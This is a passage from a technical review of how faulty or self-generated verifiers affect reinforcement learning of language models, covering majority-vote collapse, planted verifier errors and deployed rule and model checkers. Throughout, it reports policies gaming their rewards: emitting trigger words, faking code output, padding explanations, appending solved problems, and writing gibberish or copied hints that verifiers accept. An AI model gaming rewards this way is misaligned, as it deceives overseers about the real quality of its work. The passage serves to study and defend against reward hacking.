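The evidence that these solutions harm training is weaker. The researchers ran four rounds of DPO on pairs of accepted and rejected solutions. With 16 samples per problem, the average accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on five maths benchmarks fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth. With only two samples per problem, it was 21.7% after the fourth round. But on Qwen3-4B, 16 samples gave the best result. When the researchers limited every Llama run to 5,000 pairs, accuracy was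 between 21.3% and 21.4% for any number of samples from 2 to 16.

In another test on the Llama model, Rao and colleagues replaced a fifth of the correct answers with 0. With 16 attempts, the generator produced false positives, solutions with the answer 0, for 28.1% of the corrupted problems, compared with 4.3% with two attempts. Yet after four rounds, the version with 16 attempts scored higher, at 19.1% compared with 12.7%. They attribute the lower score to a shortage of useful training pairs.

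The paper's own method, PACE, draws two solutions to each problem. If both are wrong, the model sees one of them along with the correct answer and writes a corrected version. PACE then removes the final answer from the correction and keeps the correction only if the model can derive the answer again from the remaining steps. PACE reached 20.4% with the corrupted labels. With clean labels it reached 22.2% and took about a fifth as long per problem as drawing 16 samples.

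### The majority answer as the label

Without an answer key, a developer can treat the model's most common answer as correct. In the opening example that answer is 47, so reinforcement learning would encourage the three solutions that overlook "but not by both" and discourage the sound solution G exactly as much as F.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using majority votes in place of true labels. At each step the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward of 1 if its answer matched the majority answer. Early in training, accuracy on separate test problems rose about as fast as with true labels. Accuracy peaked at roughly double its starting level.

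On two of the three training sets, peak accuracy matched the best result from true labels. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,400 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the level that training with true labels eventually reached. It then collapsed as the reward jumped towards its maximum. The model had begun to write near-random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem. This is an optimal strategy under such a reward because the samples always agree.

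He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) prove in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* that if the majority answer to a single problem stays the same and each update makes it more likely, its probability approaches 1, whether it is right or wrong. If every update doubled the odds of the answer 47, for example, its probability would rise from 0.375 to 0.998 in ten updates. When they trained a model on 25 problems, one at a time and with a related reward for confidence, its preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three.

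### How late the collapse comes

He et al. tuned the training settings for five rewards based on agreement among a model's own answers or on its confidence, and performance eventually declined under nearly every setting. With the most stable settings, training on the majority answer collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the DAPO dataset. In Shafayat et al.'s experiments, performance peaked after about half a pass. The two studies used different models, so better settings may explain only part of the delay.

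How long training keeps working depends heavily on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a Qwen model of the same size already trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning still had over 80% of its rewards right at the end of the run. Under settings chosen to hasten collapse, seven models lasted between 14 and 195 steps, and the longer-lasting ones also gained more from training with true labels. He et al. therefore propose the collapse step as a test of which model to train that takes little compute. They say the test needs no labels, but measuring the collapse step does require them, because collapse is defined as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones.

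Over 600 steps, Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed when it trained on 512 or more problems, but not when it trained on 32 or 128. It even improved on other benchmarks after training on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. He and colleagues therefore recommend the method mainly for test-time training, in which a model trains on the unlabelled test questions before answering them. Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse in that setting, though training improved the majority vote only modestly. They suggest that the votes on a few dozen problems soon become unanimous, after which every sample earns the same reward and training has no further effect.

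Even with a small set of test questions, training a model on its own majority answers can lower its accuracy if most of those answers are wrong at the start. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. Almost all the majority answers were wrong from the start. With training, the model's sampled answers came to agree nearly always, and its accuracy fell to zero. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the share of questions with a wrong majority rises sharply with difficulty, so the risk is greatest on hard tests.

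### Why wrong votes help at first

Training on wrong labels can improve performance on other problems early on, which should not happen if those labels only reinforced wrong answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains these gains by looking at whole batches. Each training step adds up the updates from all the problems in a batch and applies the sum to one set of parameters. At usual batch sizes, less than 1% of the change in a model's output on a problem came from that problem's own label.

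The effect of wrong labels therefore depends on whether their errors add up. Correct labels push the parameters partly in a common direction, so their combined effect grows in proportion to the number of problems. If wrong labels push in unrelated directions, their combined effect grows only with the square root of that number. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update made correct solutions more likely on an estimated 82% of those 76 problems. Across five models, the updates from majority labels and true labels pointed in the same direction after correction for the noise from using a limited number of problems.

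This equivalence holds for a single step but not for a whole run, where training with true labels still gave better final results. It also fails when the errors are systematic. Flipping 30% of the true labels at random left the direction of the update unchanged, but that direction was lost when the same share was flipped by a common rule, such as always marking the longest correct solutions wrong.

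A single template answer to every problem is an extreme case of a shared error. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) likewise traces collapse to the influence that problems have on one another, which it finds grows with the size of the training set. Removing the shared component of the updates prevented collapse in one set-up, and restoring it brought collapse back. In a neural network, however, the instability moved to another shared pattern and accuracy still suffered. The influence between problems that cancels scattered errors early in training can therefore also spread a shared error.

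### How much outside checking is enough

A few true labels are enough to show when to stop training. Shafayat and colleagues set aside 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems, and stopped when accuracy on those problems peaked. At that point, accuracy on the other test sets was also close to its best. Stopping there preserves the gains already made but does not let training continue.

Two of their remedies extended training without true labels. One was to fix the labels as the original model's majority answers, so the policy could no longer increase its reward by changing which answers counted as correct. This kept training stable and worked about as well as updated labels did up to their peak. The other was to train only on the third of the problems with the strongest majorities. Accuracy kept improving over three passes through this subset and came close to that of training on all of DAPO with true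 labels.

True labels can also replace some of the wrong votes. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares ways of choosing which problems to label, and its best strategy substantially reduced collapse. But every strategy chose only among problems whose majority answer was wrong, and a developer can't identify those without already having the labels. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead gives more weight to votes that pass a check with external tools. None of these experiments establishes how much outside checking is needed to prevent collapse in a long run.

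### Retraining the reward model between rounds

When the verifier is a reward model, the developer can collect new labels and retrain it after each round. In a four-round experiment by Wolf and colleagues, pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. The gold model's score turned negative in the first round once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point, but stayed positive at the same distance in the fourth round.

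The researchers also compared three starting points for the policy in each round. Returning to the original policy was the most reliable. Continuing from the latest policy did worst, and its average true reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. The policy had overoptimised the early reward models and lost so much of its variety that better reward models could not correct it. Starting from a weighted average of the previous round's starting and final parameters led to steady improvement but could not recover the worst runs.

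Starting over in each round discards what the policy learned in the previous one and keeps only the data. V-STaR also starts over, training every generator from the original pretrained model.

Combining the reward models from different rounds was less useful than pooling their data. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging their scores or their parameters gave no clear improvement over using the latest model alone. With 160-million-parameter models, averaging the scores or taking the lowest one nearly matched pooling the data by the fourth round, but both methods require running every earlier reward model on each response.

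## Reinforcement learning with deliberately faulty verifiers

Researchers test whether a rising reward reflects better solutions by training a policy with a deliberately faulty checker on tasks that a program can check exactly. The exact checker grades the same samples, so researchers know the true reward at every step. Because they chose the errors, they also know what caused any gap between the two rewards. Hou's experiment with flipped GSM8K verdicts used this design, and later studies introduce errors that a policy can learn to exploit.

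### The effect of a false positive on one update

Most of these studies use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, or a close variant. It turns the rewards r_i of a group of samples for one problem into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes a sample more likely and a negative one less likely. If all samples in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group has no effect.

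Suppose the policy writes one correct sample and three wrong ones, W1, W2 and W3. The advantages depend on which samples the verifier accepts.

| Accepted samples | Correct | W1 | W2 | W3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct only | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Correct and W1 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Correct, W1 and W2 | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| All four | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| W1 only | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

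Each false positive weakens the push towards the correct sample. If the verifier also rejects the correct sample, training discourages it.

A correct answer can lose probability while earning the full reward, because probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the policy gives the correct answer with probability 0.1, a wrong answer that the verifier accepts with probability 0.5, and four other wrong answers with probability 0.1 each. In a simple model with one adjustable parameter per answer, the average update raises the accepted wrong answer's parameter five times as much as the correct answer's, because the policy samples it five times as often. After a small step, the accepted wrong answer becomes more likely and the correct one less likely.

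### Random errors

An error is random if its chance depends only on whether the sample is correct. A correct sample then earns an average reward of τ, the true positive rate, and a wrong one earns f, the false positive rate. Subtracting the group mean lowers both by the same amount, so the difference remains J = τ − f, which is Youden's index. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the average difference in advantage between correct and wrong samples in a large group:

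difference = J / σ, where σ = √(s(1 − s))

As before, s = τp + f(1 − p) is the chance that the verifier accepts a sample when the solve rate is p.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, use this difference to describe how the solve rate on a problem changes during training. In the simplest case, with one kind of correct solution and one kind of wrong one,

dp/dt = η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

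where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction. If J is positive, p rises towards 1. If J is zero, p has no tendency to move, and if J is negative, it falls towards 0. Rad and colleagues conclude that random errors with a positive J change the speed of learning but not where it ends. Nothing can be learned if p starts at exactly 0, because the policy never writes a correct solution to reinforce.

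Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 Python problems and flipped test results at random to simulate a faulty verifier. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. The table shows averages over five runs.

| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
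| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the theory, but the claim about the end point remains untested. Training stopped after two passes through the data, when accuracy with the noisier verifiers was still well below accuracy with the exact one.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes about twice as long when J is 0.5. This is correct for problems with a solve rate of 0.5, but the delay is longer on hard problems because of σ. With τ = 0.75 and f = 0.25, learning at a solve rate of 0.02 is about six times slower than with an exact checker.

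The two verifiers with J = 0.3 show that the kind of error matters too. The difference in advantage explains this better than the late-training result that Rad and colleagues relate it to. That result predicts the opposite, because it implies that wrong solutions disappear faster when there are no false negatives. At a solve rate of 0.13, the difference in advantage is 1.55 for the verifier with only false negatives and 0.68 for the one with only false positives. At a solve rate of 0.9, it is 0.68 for the first and 1.76 for the second. False positives should therefore do more harm while the policy is weak, and false negatives should do more once it is strong.

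In another experiment with planted errors, *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) reports that false positives lowered scores more than false negatives did. A model with 1.5 billion parameters averaged 48.4% on six benchmarks after training with a clean verifier, 47.8% with 10% false negatives and 46.8% with 10% false positives.

### Limits on tolerance for random errors

Models differ in how much random error they tolerate. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after training with the verdicts on 40% of the questions reversed, compared with 75.9% after clean training. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were reversed, although J was still 0.4.

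A KL penalty can also make the loss permanent. In Rad and colleagues' equations, a policy with this penalty settles at a solve rate below 1 that depends on J, so longer training doesn't close the gap. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed training length in which random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. Those runs left out clipping, the usual limit on how far one update can change a sample's probability. Restoring clipping recovered about 6 points in a short test, so the set-up may account for part of the loss.

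It also matters whether errors affect single samples or whole groups. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP exercises, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. One variant reversed every test result for a group with probability e. This either leaves the group's advantages unchanged or reverses their signs, so the average advantage is (1 − 2e) times the clean one. Late in training, the true reward stayed within 1 point of the clean run's 0.890 for the tested error rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. From 40% it dropped substantially. With 90 validation problems and a few runs per setting, the confidence interval at 20% includes a loss of 2.9 points.

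Reversing the rewards of single samples did more harm than reversing those of whole groups. At an error rate of 10%, the best true reward was 0.864 with single samples reversed, 0.891 with whole groups reversed, and 0.900 with clean training. One likely reason is that, as in Hou's experiment, reversing one sample in a group where every sample fails can give a wrong solution a higher reward than the rest, while reversing the whole group leaves all its rewards equal.

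In all these experiments, the errors were drawn afresh each time or had no pattern, so the policy had nothing to exploit.

### Errors with a pattern

An error is systematic if it depends on some feature of the problem or the sample, such as a phrase or an answer format. The policy can learn to produce or avoid that feature, which changes the verifier's error rates during training even though the verifier stays the same.

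Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested this on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can generate unlimited new sums and check the answers exactly. They trained two models from different families, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, with a variant of GRPO that drew four samples per question. Each run lasted 500 steps and never repeated a question. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on 500 new questions.

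| Planted error | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
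| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Egashira and colleagues distinguish three outcomes:

- **Delay:** accuracy rises more slowly but ends close to that of clean training.
- **Plateau:** accuracy rises and then levels off well below it.
- **Collapse:** accuracy eventually falls, often to almost nothing.

Random errors and format-based rejections delayed learning. When the verifier rejected a format, the policy first stopped using it and then learned normally. However, one OLMo run was still 13.5 points behind after training with half its correct answers rejected.

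Even rejecting every answer in English only caused a longer delay. At first, the verifier rejected nearly all correct answers, but Qwen avoided rejection by switching to Chinese, and OLMo did so by inserting repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Rejections do more damage when the policy can't avoid them, for example if the verifier rejects every answer in some subject.

Accepting answers that were only close to correct caused a plateau. By about step 50, the verifier accepted almost every wrong answer the policy produced, so in most groups all the answers got the same reward and the group had no effect on training. In the random-error formula, f had risen to nearly 1 and J had fallen to nearly 0.

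### Why one keyword was worse than another

Both keywords earned a full reward on any question, but the policies learned different habits. With "Certainly", the policy opened its response with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. Qwen still found the right answer at least once in 16 attempts on 90.0% of questions, compared with 91.0% after clean training. With "python", the policy wrote code it could not run and made up the output. For the sum above, it gave −33.054 instead of 79.637.

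To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = average exact-checker advantage of the samples that contain t

The measure is positive if samples containing the trigger tend to be better than others in their group, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then trained OLMo dozens of times, each time rewarding a different three-word phrase that had appeared in 5% to 15% of its original samples.

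| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to plateaus, even when they were rare at first, because the policy learned them along with correct solutions. Those with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse if common but did little harm if rare. After training on "reason step by", the policy repeated its instructions without answering.

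Group size may help explain why initial frequency matters. If a trigger phrase appears in 5.9% of samples, only 22% of groups of four contain it, and in the rest the verifier rewards only correct answers. If it appears in 12.8% of samples, 42% of groups contain it. In another test, where the trigger was "python", Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote the word during training, so it learned as if the verifier were exact.

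The verifier's initial error rate predicted the results poorly. The researchers halved the range of close answers that the verifier accepted, keeping only those above the correct answer or only those below it. The verifier made fewer errors at the start, but the results were worse, especially for OLMo. A one-sided range probably teaches the policy to overestimate or underestimate.

Whether the policy exploits a trigger also depends on how reliably the trigger works. When "python" produced a false acceptance only half the time, the policy did not exploit it, and training was almost normal.

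### Bringing in the exact checker

Egashira and colleagues also tested whether occasional use of the exact checker could prevent training from failing. When they used it once every 10 steps, runs that would otherwise have plateaued were mostly only delayed. With "python", the same schedule only slightly slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact checker on every second step.

Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger but combined it with correct work. The faulty checker accepted all such samples, so only the exact checker continued to affect training. If a developer removed the exact checker from this mixture, the policy would still produce the trigger in most of its responses.

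The main patterns held across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms, and in OLMo3-32B. The full comparison covered only the two small base models and OLMo3-32B on this one arithmetic task, so the intervals of 2 and 10 steps are not general recommendations.

### How reward can rise while correctness falls

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a condition for this to happen. They analyse gradient flow, an idealised form of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps. The verifier accepts every correct response and some wrong ones. Let a be the share of responses it accepts, and q the share of accepted responses that are wrong, so correctness is a(1 − q). Correctness falls whenever

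a × dq/dt > (1 − q) × da/dt

For example, if acceptance rises from 0.60 to 0.80 while q rises from 0.30 to 0.50, correctness falls from 0.42 to 0.40.

Two effects determine whether q, the share of accepted errors, grows. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so a larger share tends to reinforce itself. Because all responses depend on the same parameters, an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. This second effect can also work in the opposite direction and stop q from growing. In a small simulation, correctness rose throughout when q started at 0.1, rose and then fell when q started at 0.3, and fell throughout when q started at 0.5.

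The researchers also trained Qwen2-0.5B to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The faulty verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% incorrect responses that the verifier accepted and 40% responses that it rejected. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of responses to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

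If the starting policy reproduced that mixture, f was 0.3/0.7 and J was 0.57, so the random-error theory would have predicted learning. The theory fails here because the policy could reliably get wrong answers accepted by copying the hint.

Moya and colleagues prove that no one can detect such errors from the training record alone. For any record of prompts, responses and verdicts, there is one possible answer key under which all the accepted responses are correct and another under which some are wrong, and training would proceed identically under both. A person or model judge that reads the responses might still find the errors, but only by using other information about what is correct.

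Their remedy uses audits that reveal whether an accepted response is correct. Each step includes an adjustment to make the audited errors less likely, with any part that would change how fast acceptance is rising removed. Correctness reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. The audits were always right and the task had one obvious shortcut, so a messier task may need more audits.

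### Errors that many problems share

Egashira and colleagues' keywords worked on every question, but a natural false positive may work on only one. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) tested how much this difference matters. The policy was a transformer with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied two digits from 2 to 9. There were only 64 problems and 100 possible answers, so the researchers could calculate every probability exactly instead of sampling.

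The verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer to each problem, which kept its false positive rate at 1 in 99. The experiment varied only how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer. Before training, the wrong answers held 12.8% of the probability the model gave to accepted answers, averaged over problems.

When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one problem, training cut the share of these answers to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97.4%. When it accepted the same wrong answer on all 64 problems, that answer's share ended at 16.0% on average and accuracy at 84.0%, though the final share ranged from 2% to 56% across ten runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share of the shared wrong answer grew in every run, by 60 percentage points on average, while the share of the single-problem ones still shrank.

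At the exact optimum for reward with a KL penalty, two responses to a problem that earn the same reward keep their original relative probabilities, so training would not change the share of wrong answers among the accepted ones. Ordinary training does not preserve this share because all problems share the same parameters. An error becomes more likely across problems each time the verifier accepts it on one of them, and less likely each time the verifier rejects it. When the researchers gave each problem its own copy of the model, the number of problems sharing the error no longer mattered.

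This affects which verifier errors a developer should fix first. In another experiment, the verifier accepted both a universal wrong answer and an isolated one on each problem. Removing either kind eliminated the same number of errors, but accuracy reached 98.7% after removing the universal one and 90.9% after removing the isolated ones. At the higher learning rate, the gap grew to 38 points. The faulty verifier's reward was at least 0.973 in every case, so the difference did not show up in that reward.

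Shared errors in this experiment were always identical two-digit strings, which the researchers had taught the model before reinforcement learning. Two errors from a large language model may share a style of reasoning but no words, and nobody has yet measured how strongly such errors reinforce each other.

### Seven degraded verifiers and an exact one

The planted errors so far concern final answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task where a program can also grade the reasons given for an answer. A set of access rules allows or blocks an action according to ten facts, such as the tool and the user's role. There are only 124,416 combinations of these facts, so a program can work out exactly which ones determined each decision. The model being trained explains a decision, and the exact reward is high if the explanation cites the facts that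 determined it and no others.

Before training, the researchers measured each verifier's selection error, which is how often it preferred the worse of two explanations with different true scores, counting ties as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps with each verifier. The starting model had a true score of 0.731. Where the table gives two final scores, they come from two runs.

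| Verifier | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Confuses related facts | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses rules with one missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Model judge finds the cited facts | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Ignores irrelevant facts in the explanation | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads each fact with 15% probability | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only that the cited facts suffice | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
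| Checks only the decision | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The selection error for the model judge comes from the rules used in training, and the others from a separate set of test explanations.

Two of the verifiers failed because they could not detect padding. Citing all ten facts is always sufficient to determine the decision, so the policy trained on sufficiency cited more and more of them. In one run, its score from the faulty verifier reached 0.940 while its true score fell to 0.667. Training on the decision alone failed because almost every sample stated the right decision, so the rewards within a group were usually equal and 137 of the 150 steps had no effect.

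Misreading 15% of facts corrupts about 80% of the verdicts, because each explanation contains ten facts. With a 5% misreading rate, the final score was 0.821, close to the score from exact training. The verifier with a missing rule often gave the wrong score but usually ranked explanations correctly, and GRPO depends mainly on the ranking.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to the loss in true score relative to exact training:

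loss ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with any effect

The fitted β was 1.81 for verifiers that overrated explanations on average and 0.77 for those that underrated them, so overrating did more than twice as much damage for the same amount of misranking. The researchers fitted the formula after these runs, and it predicted only about half of the loss caused by checking the decision alone.

A second implementation supported the direction of the effects but not their size. Training on sufficiency lowered the true score in all ten new runs, and by more than two standard errors in seven. The losses ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with about 0.218 in the original runs. The researchers tested and ruled out several explanations for the difference, including the precision of the model's weights.

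The audit is useful because it requires no training run, but it can find only the weaknesses that its test explanations cover, so a verifier with an unforeseen weakness could pass. In this case, the test explanations included padded ones, and the policies later exploited the verifier by padding their explanations.

### From planted errors to natural ones

Planting an error in a verifier shows what that fault can do, but not how often real verifiers have such faults. Egashira and colleagues knew each trigger in advance, so they could count how often the untrained policy used it. A developer with a real test suite or model judge can't make this count because they have no list of triggers.

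Real verifiers may also have several faults that interact. When Egashira and colleagues combined the "Certainly" error with the rejection of English answers, Qwen was only delayed, because it switched to Chinese and stopped writing the keyword. OLMo, which had only plateaued with "Certainly" alone, collapsed. According to *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), model judges have several entangled biases, such as favouring long or flattering responses. An experiment with one keyword can't separate the effects of these biases or predict how they combine.

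Natural errors may not be independent within a group either, although the random-error theory assumes they are. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examines this in 24,998 groups of eight samples from Qwen2.5 models. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between answer checkers' errors within groups of eight, but part of it may arise because some problems are harder to check.

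The theory also predicts that wrong solutions eventually disappear whenever J is positive. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) tested that prediction by training on test suites with natural gaps. In two of three model families, the share of false positives stayed flat, even when training ran twice as long.

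## Reinforcement learning with the verifiers used in practice

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the first model in its R1 project, with rewards from hand-written rules. A program checked final answers or ran submitted code, and another rule rewarded the required response format. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, both those that score outcomes and those that score steps, because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning.

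Other tasks still needed learned rewards. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that DeepSeek used rules wherever it could, because they resist manipulation, and a learned reward model for free-form answers and creative writing. R1's final training stage added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated), a survey.

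DeepSeek's choice assumes that policies will exploit learned verifiers but can't exploit rules. Later experiments tested both assumptions and measured what a developer loses by using rules alone.

### Rule checkers and model verifiers for maths

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared rule checkers with model verifiers that see the reference answer. Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so the researchers built a hybrid in which a model verifier reviews only the answers the rule checker rejects.

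They tried a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model in this role, both in its ordinary form and after fine-tuning on about 20,000 examples of good verification. On answers that the rule checker had rejected, fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of acceptances that were right from 68% to 73%. The full hybrid was almost equally reliable with either version. On DeepScaleR, the main training dataset, 98.6% of its acceptances were correct with the ordinary model and 98.3% with the fine-tuned one.

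In training, the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, and GPT-4o graded a sample of its answers at each checkpoint as a more trustworthy reference. When the hybrid verifier used the ordinary model, the training reward stayed close to GPT-4o's grades. With the fine-tuned model, the training reward jumped after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's grades fell steeply. The policy had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the verifier accepted both.

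The same fine-tuned verifier failed on two other training datasets. The table gives accuracy at the best checkpoint of each run, so it understates the loss of accuracy by the end of training.

| Training data and test | Before training | Rules only | Hybrid, not exploited | Hybrid, exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, six maths benchmarks | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.3 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1, same benchmarks | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
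| WebInstruct-Verified, GPQA-Diamond | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The hybrid that wasn't exploited used the ordinary model on DeepScaleR and general-verifier, a different fine-tuned verifier, on the other two datasets. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always make a verifier exploitable in training.

Training with rules alone gave scores 1.9 to 3.6 points lower than training with a hybrid verifier that stayed reliable. The largest gap, 3.6 points on GPQA-Diamond, is only about seven questions. It came from training on WebInstruct-Verified, a general science dataset on which the rule checker accepted only 47% of correct answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) also found that a strong model verifier mattered most when answers were hard to check by rule. On DeepScaleR, where many answers are single numbers, the hybrid scored 2.3 points higher than rules alone and took 25.7% more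 training time.

Huang and colleagues tried 13 kinds of nonsense answer on each verifier. The test showed that both were vulnerable, but not which one the policy would exploit. Empty symbols fooled the ordinary model 23.6% of the time and the fine-tuned one 29.5%. Gibberish fooled the ordinary model about twice as often as the fine-tuned one, yet it was the fine-tuned one that the policy later exploited with gibberish. The researchers suggest that their policy was too weak to find the ordinary model's vulnerabilities.

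The most robust verifier was xVerify-3B, which gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. Each of six representative attacks succeeded at most 1.1% of the time, and in training its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues argue that a misleading answer is more able to influence the verdict when the verifier writes out its reasoning. But xVerify had twice as many parameters and different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of written reasoning.

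Other studies of model judges support DeepSeek's caution. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which 94% of a policy's outputs ended up as the words "Thought Process:", which the judge marked as correct. In another, 5 of 10 training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly into empty responses. In a third study, the result depended on the judge's accuracy. Judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse than it was before training, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

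The second assumption, that policies can't exploit rules, fails when a rule checks the wrong property. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark in which a model should work out a general rule from examples, but the checker, an ordinary program with no learned parts, tests only whether the predicted labels are right. Trained models listed the labels one by one instead of finding a rule, and the checker's reward diverged from the true reward from about step 250.

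### Process reward models as the reward

A process reward model gives feedback even when every sample in a group has a wrong final answer, whereas the policy learns nothing from an answer checker in that case. Such groups are common on hard problems. *VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct initially earned no reward on 45.6% of the MATH problems.

Agrawal and colleagues trained separate copies of the model with different rewards, including an answer checker and the product of the step scores from a 7-billion-parameter process reward model. Their own method, VeriGate, uses the checker whenever it gives different scores to samples in a group, and uses the step scores only when every sample is wrong.

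| Reward | GSM8K, 1.5B | MATH-500, 1.5B | GSM8K, 7B | MATH-500, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | 71.11 | 39.80 | 92.33 | 61.67 |
| Process reward model | 31.16 | 14.20 | 92.00 | 61.00 |
| VeriGate | 72.10 | 41.60 | 92.33 | 62.33 |

The two figures in the first column, which Gupta and Joshi write as "71.11 → 31.16", come from separate runs with different rewards, not from different points in one training run. The drop between them is large, but it almost disappears with the 7-billion-parameter policy. A stronger policy may write more solutions that are both well presented and correct, which would make the step scores less misleading.

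The small policy had learned to write orderly, verbose solutions that contained basic errors but scored well with the process reward model. On a set of hard problems, its solutions averaged 0.51 with the model used in training and only 0.03 with another process reward model, Math-Shepherd. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 with the training model and 0.14 with Math-Shepherd. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign of better reasoning, but both policies scored less than 0.02 with the answer checker on these problems, so the evidence depends on Math-Shepherd, which is also a learned model.

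Policies have exploited process reward models in several other ways. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a policy that tried the given problem and then appended a different, already solved one. The reward model gave the whole response full marks. Training rewards reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME fell to nearly zero. Training with an outcome reward model in the same set-up also collapsed, but not until about step 400. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), every model tested exploited a process reward model trained with step labels. Another process reward model, trained without labels, rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for writing one correct step and stopping.

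These exploits work on almost any problem, which makes them easy to reinforce. After *ScalePRM* required a response format that prevented appended solutions, a process-based reward outperformed an answer checker on every benchmark tested. A learned reward can therefore outperform an answer checker, but developers first have to find and close its loopholes.

### Faulty tests that did little harm

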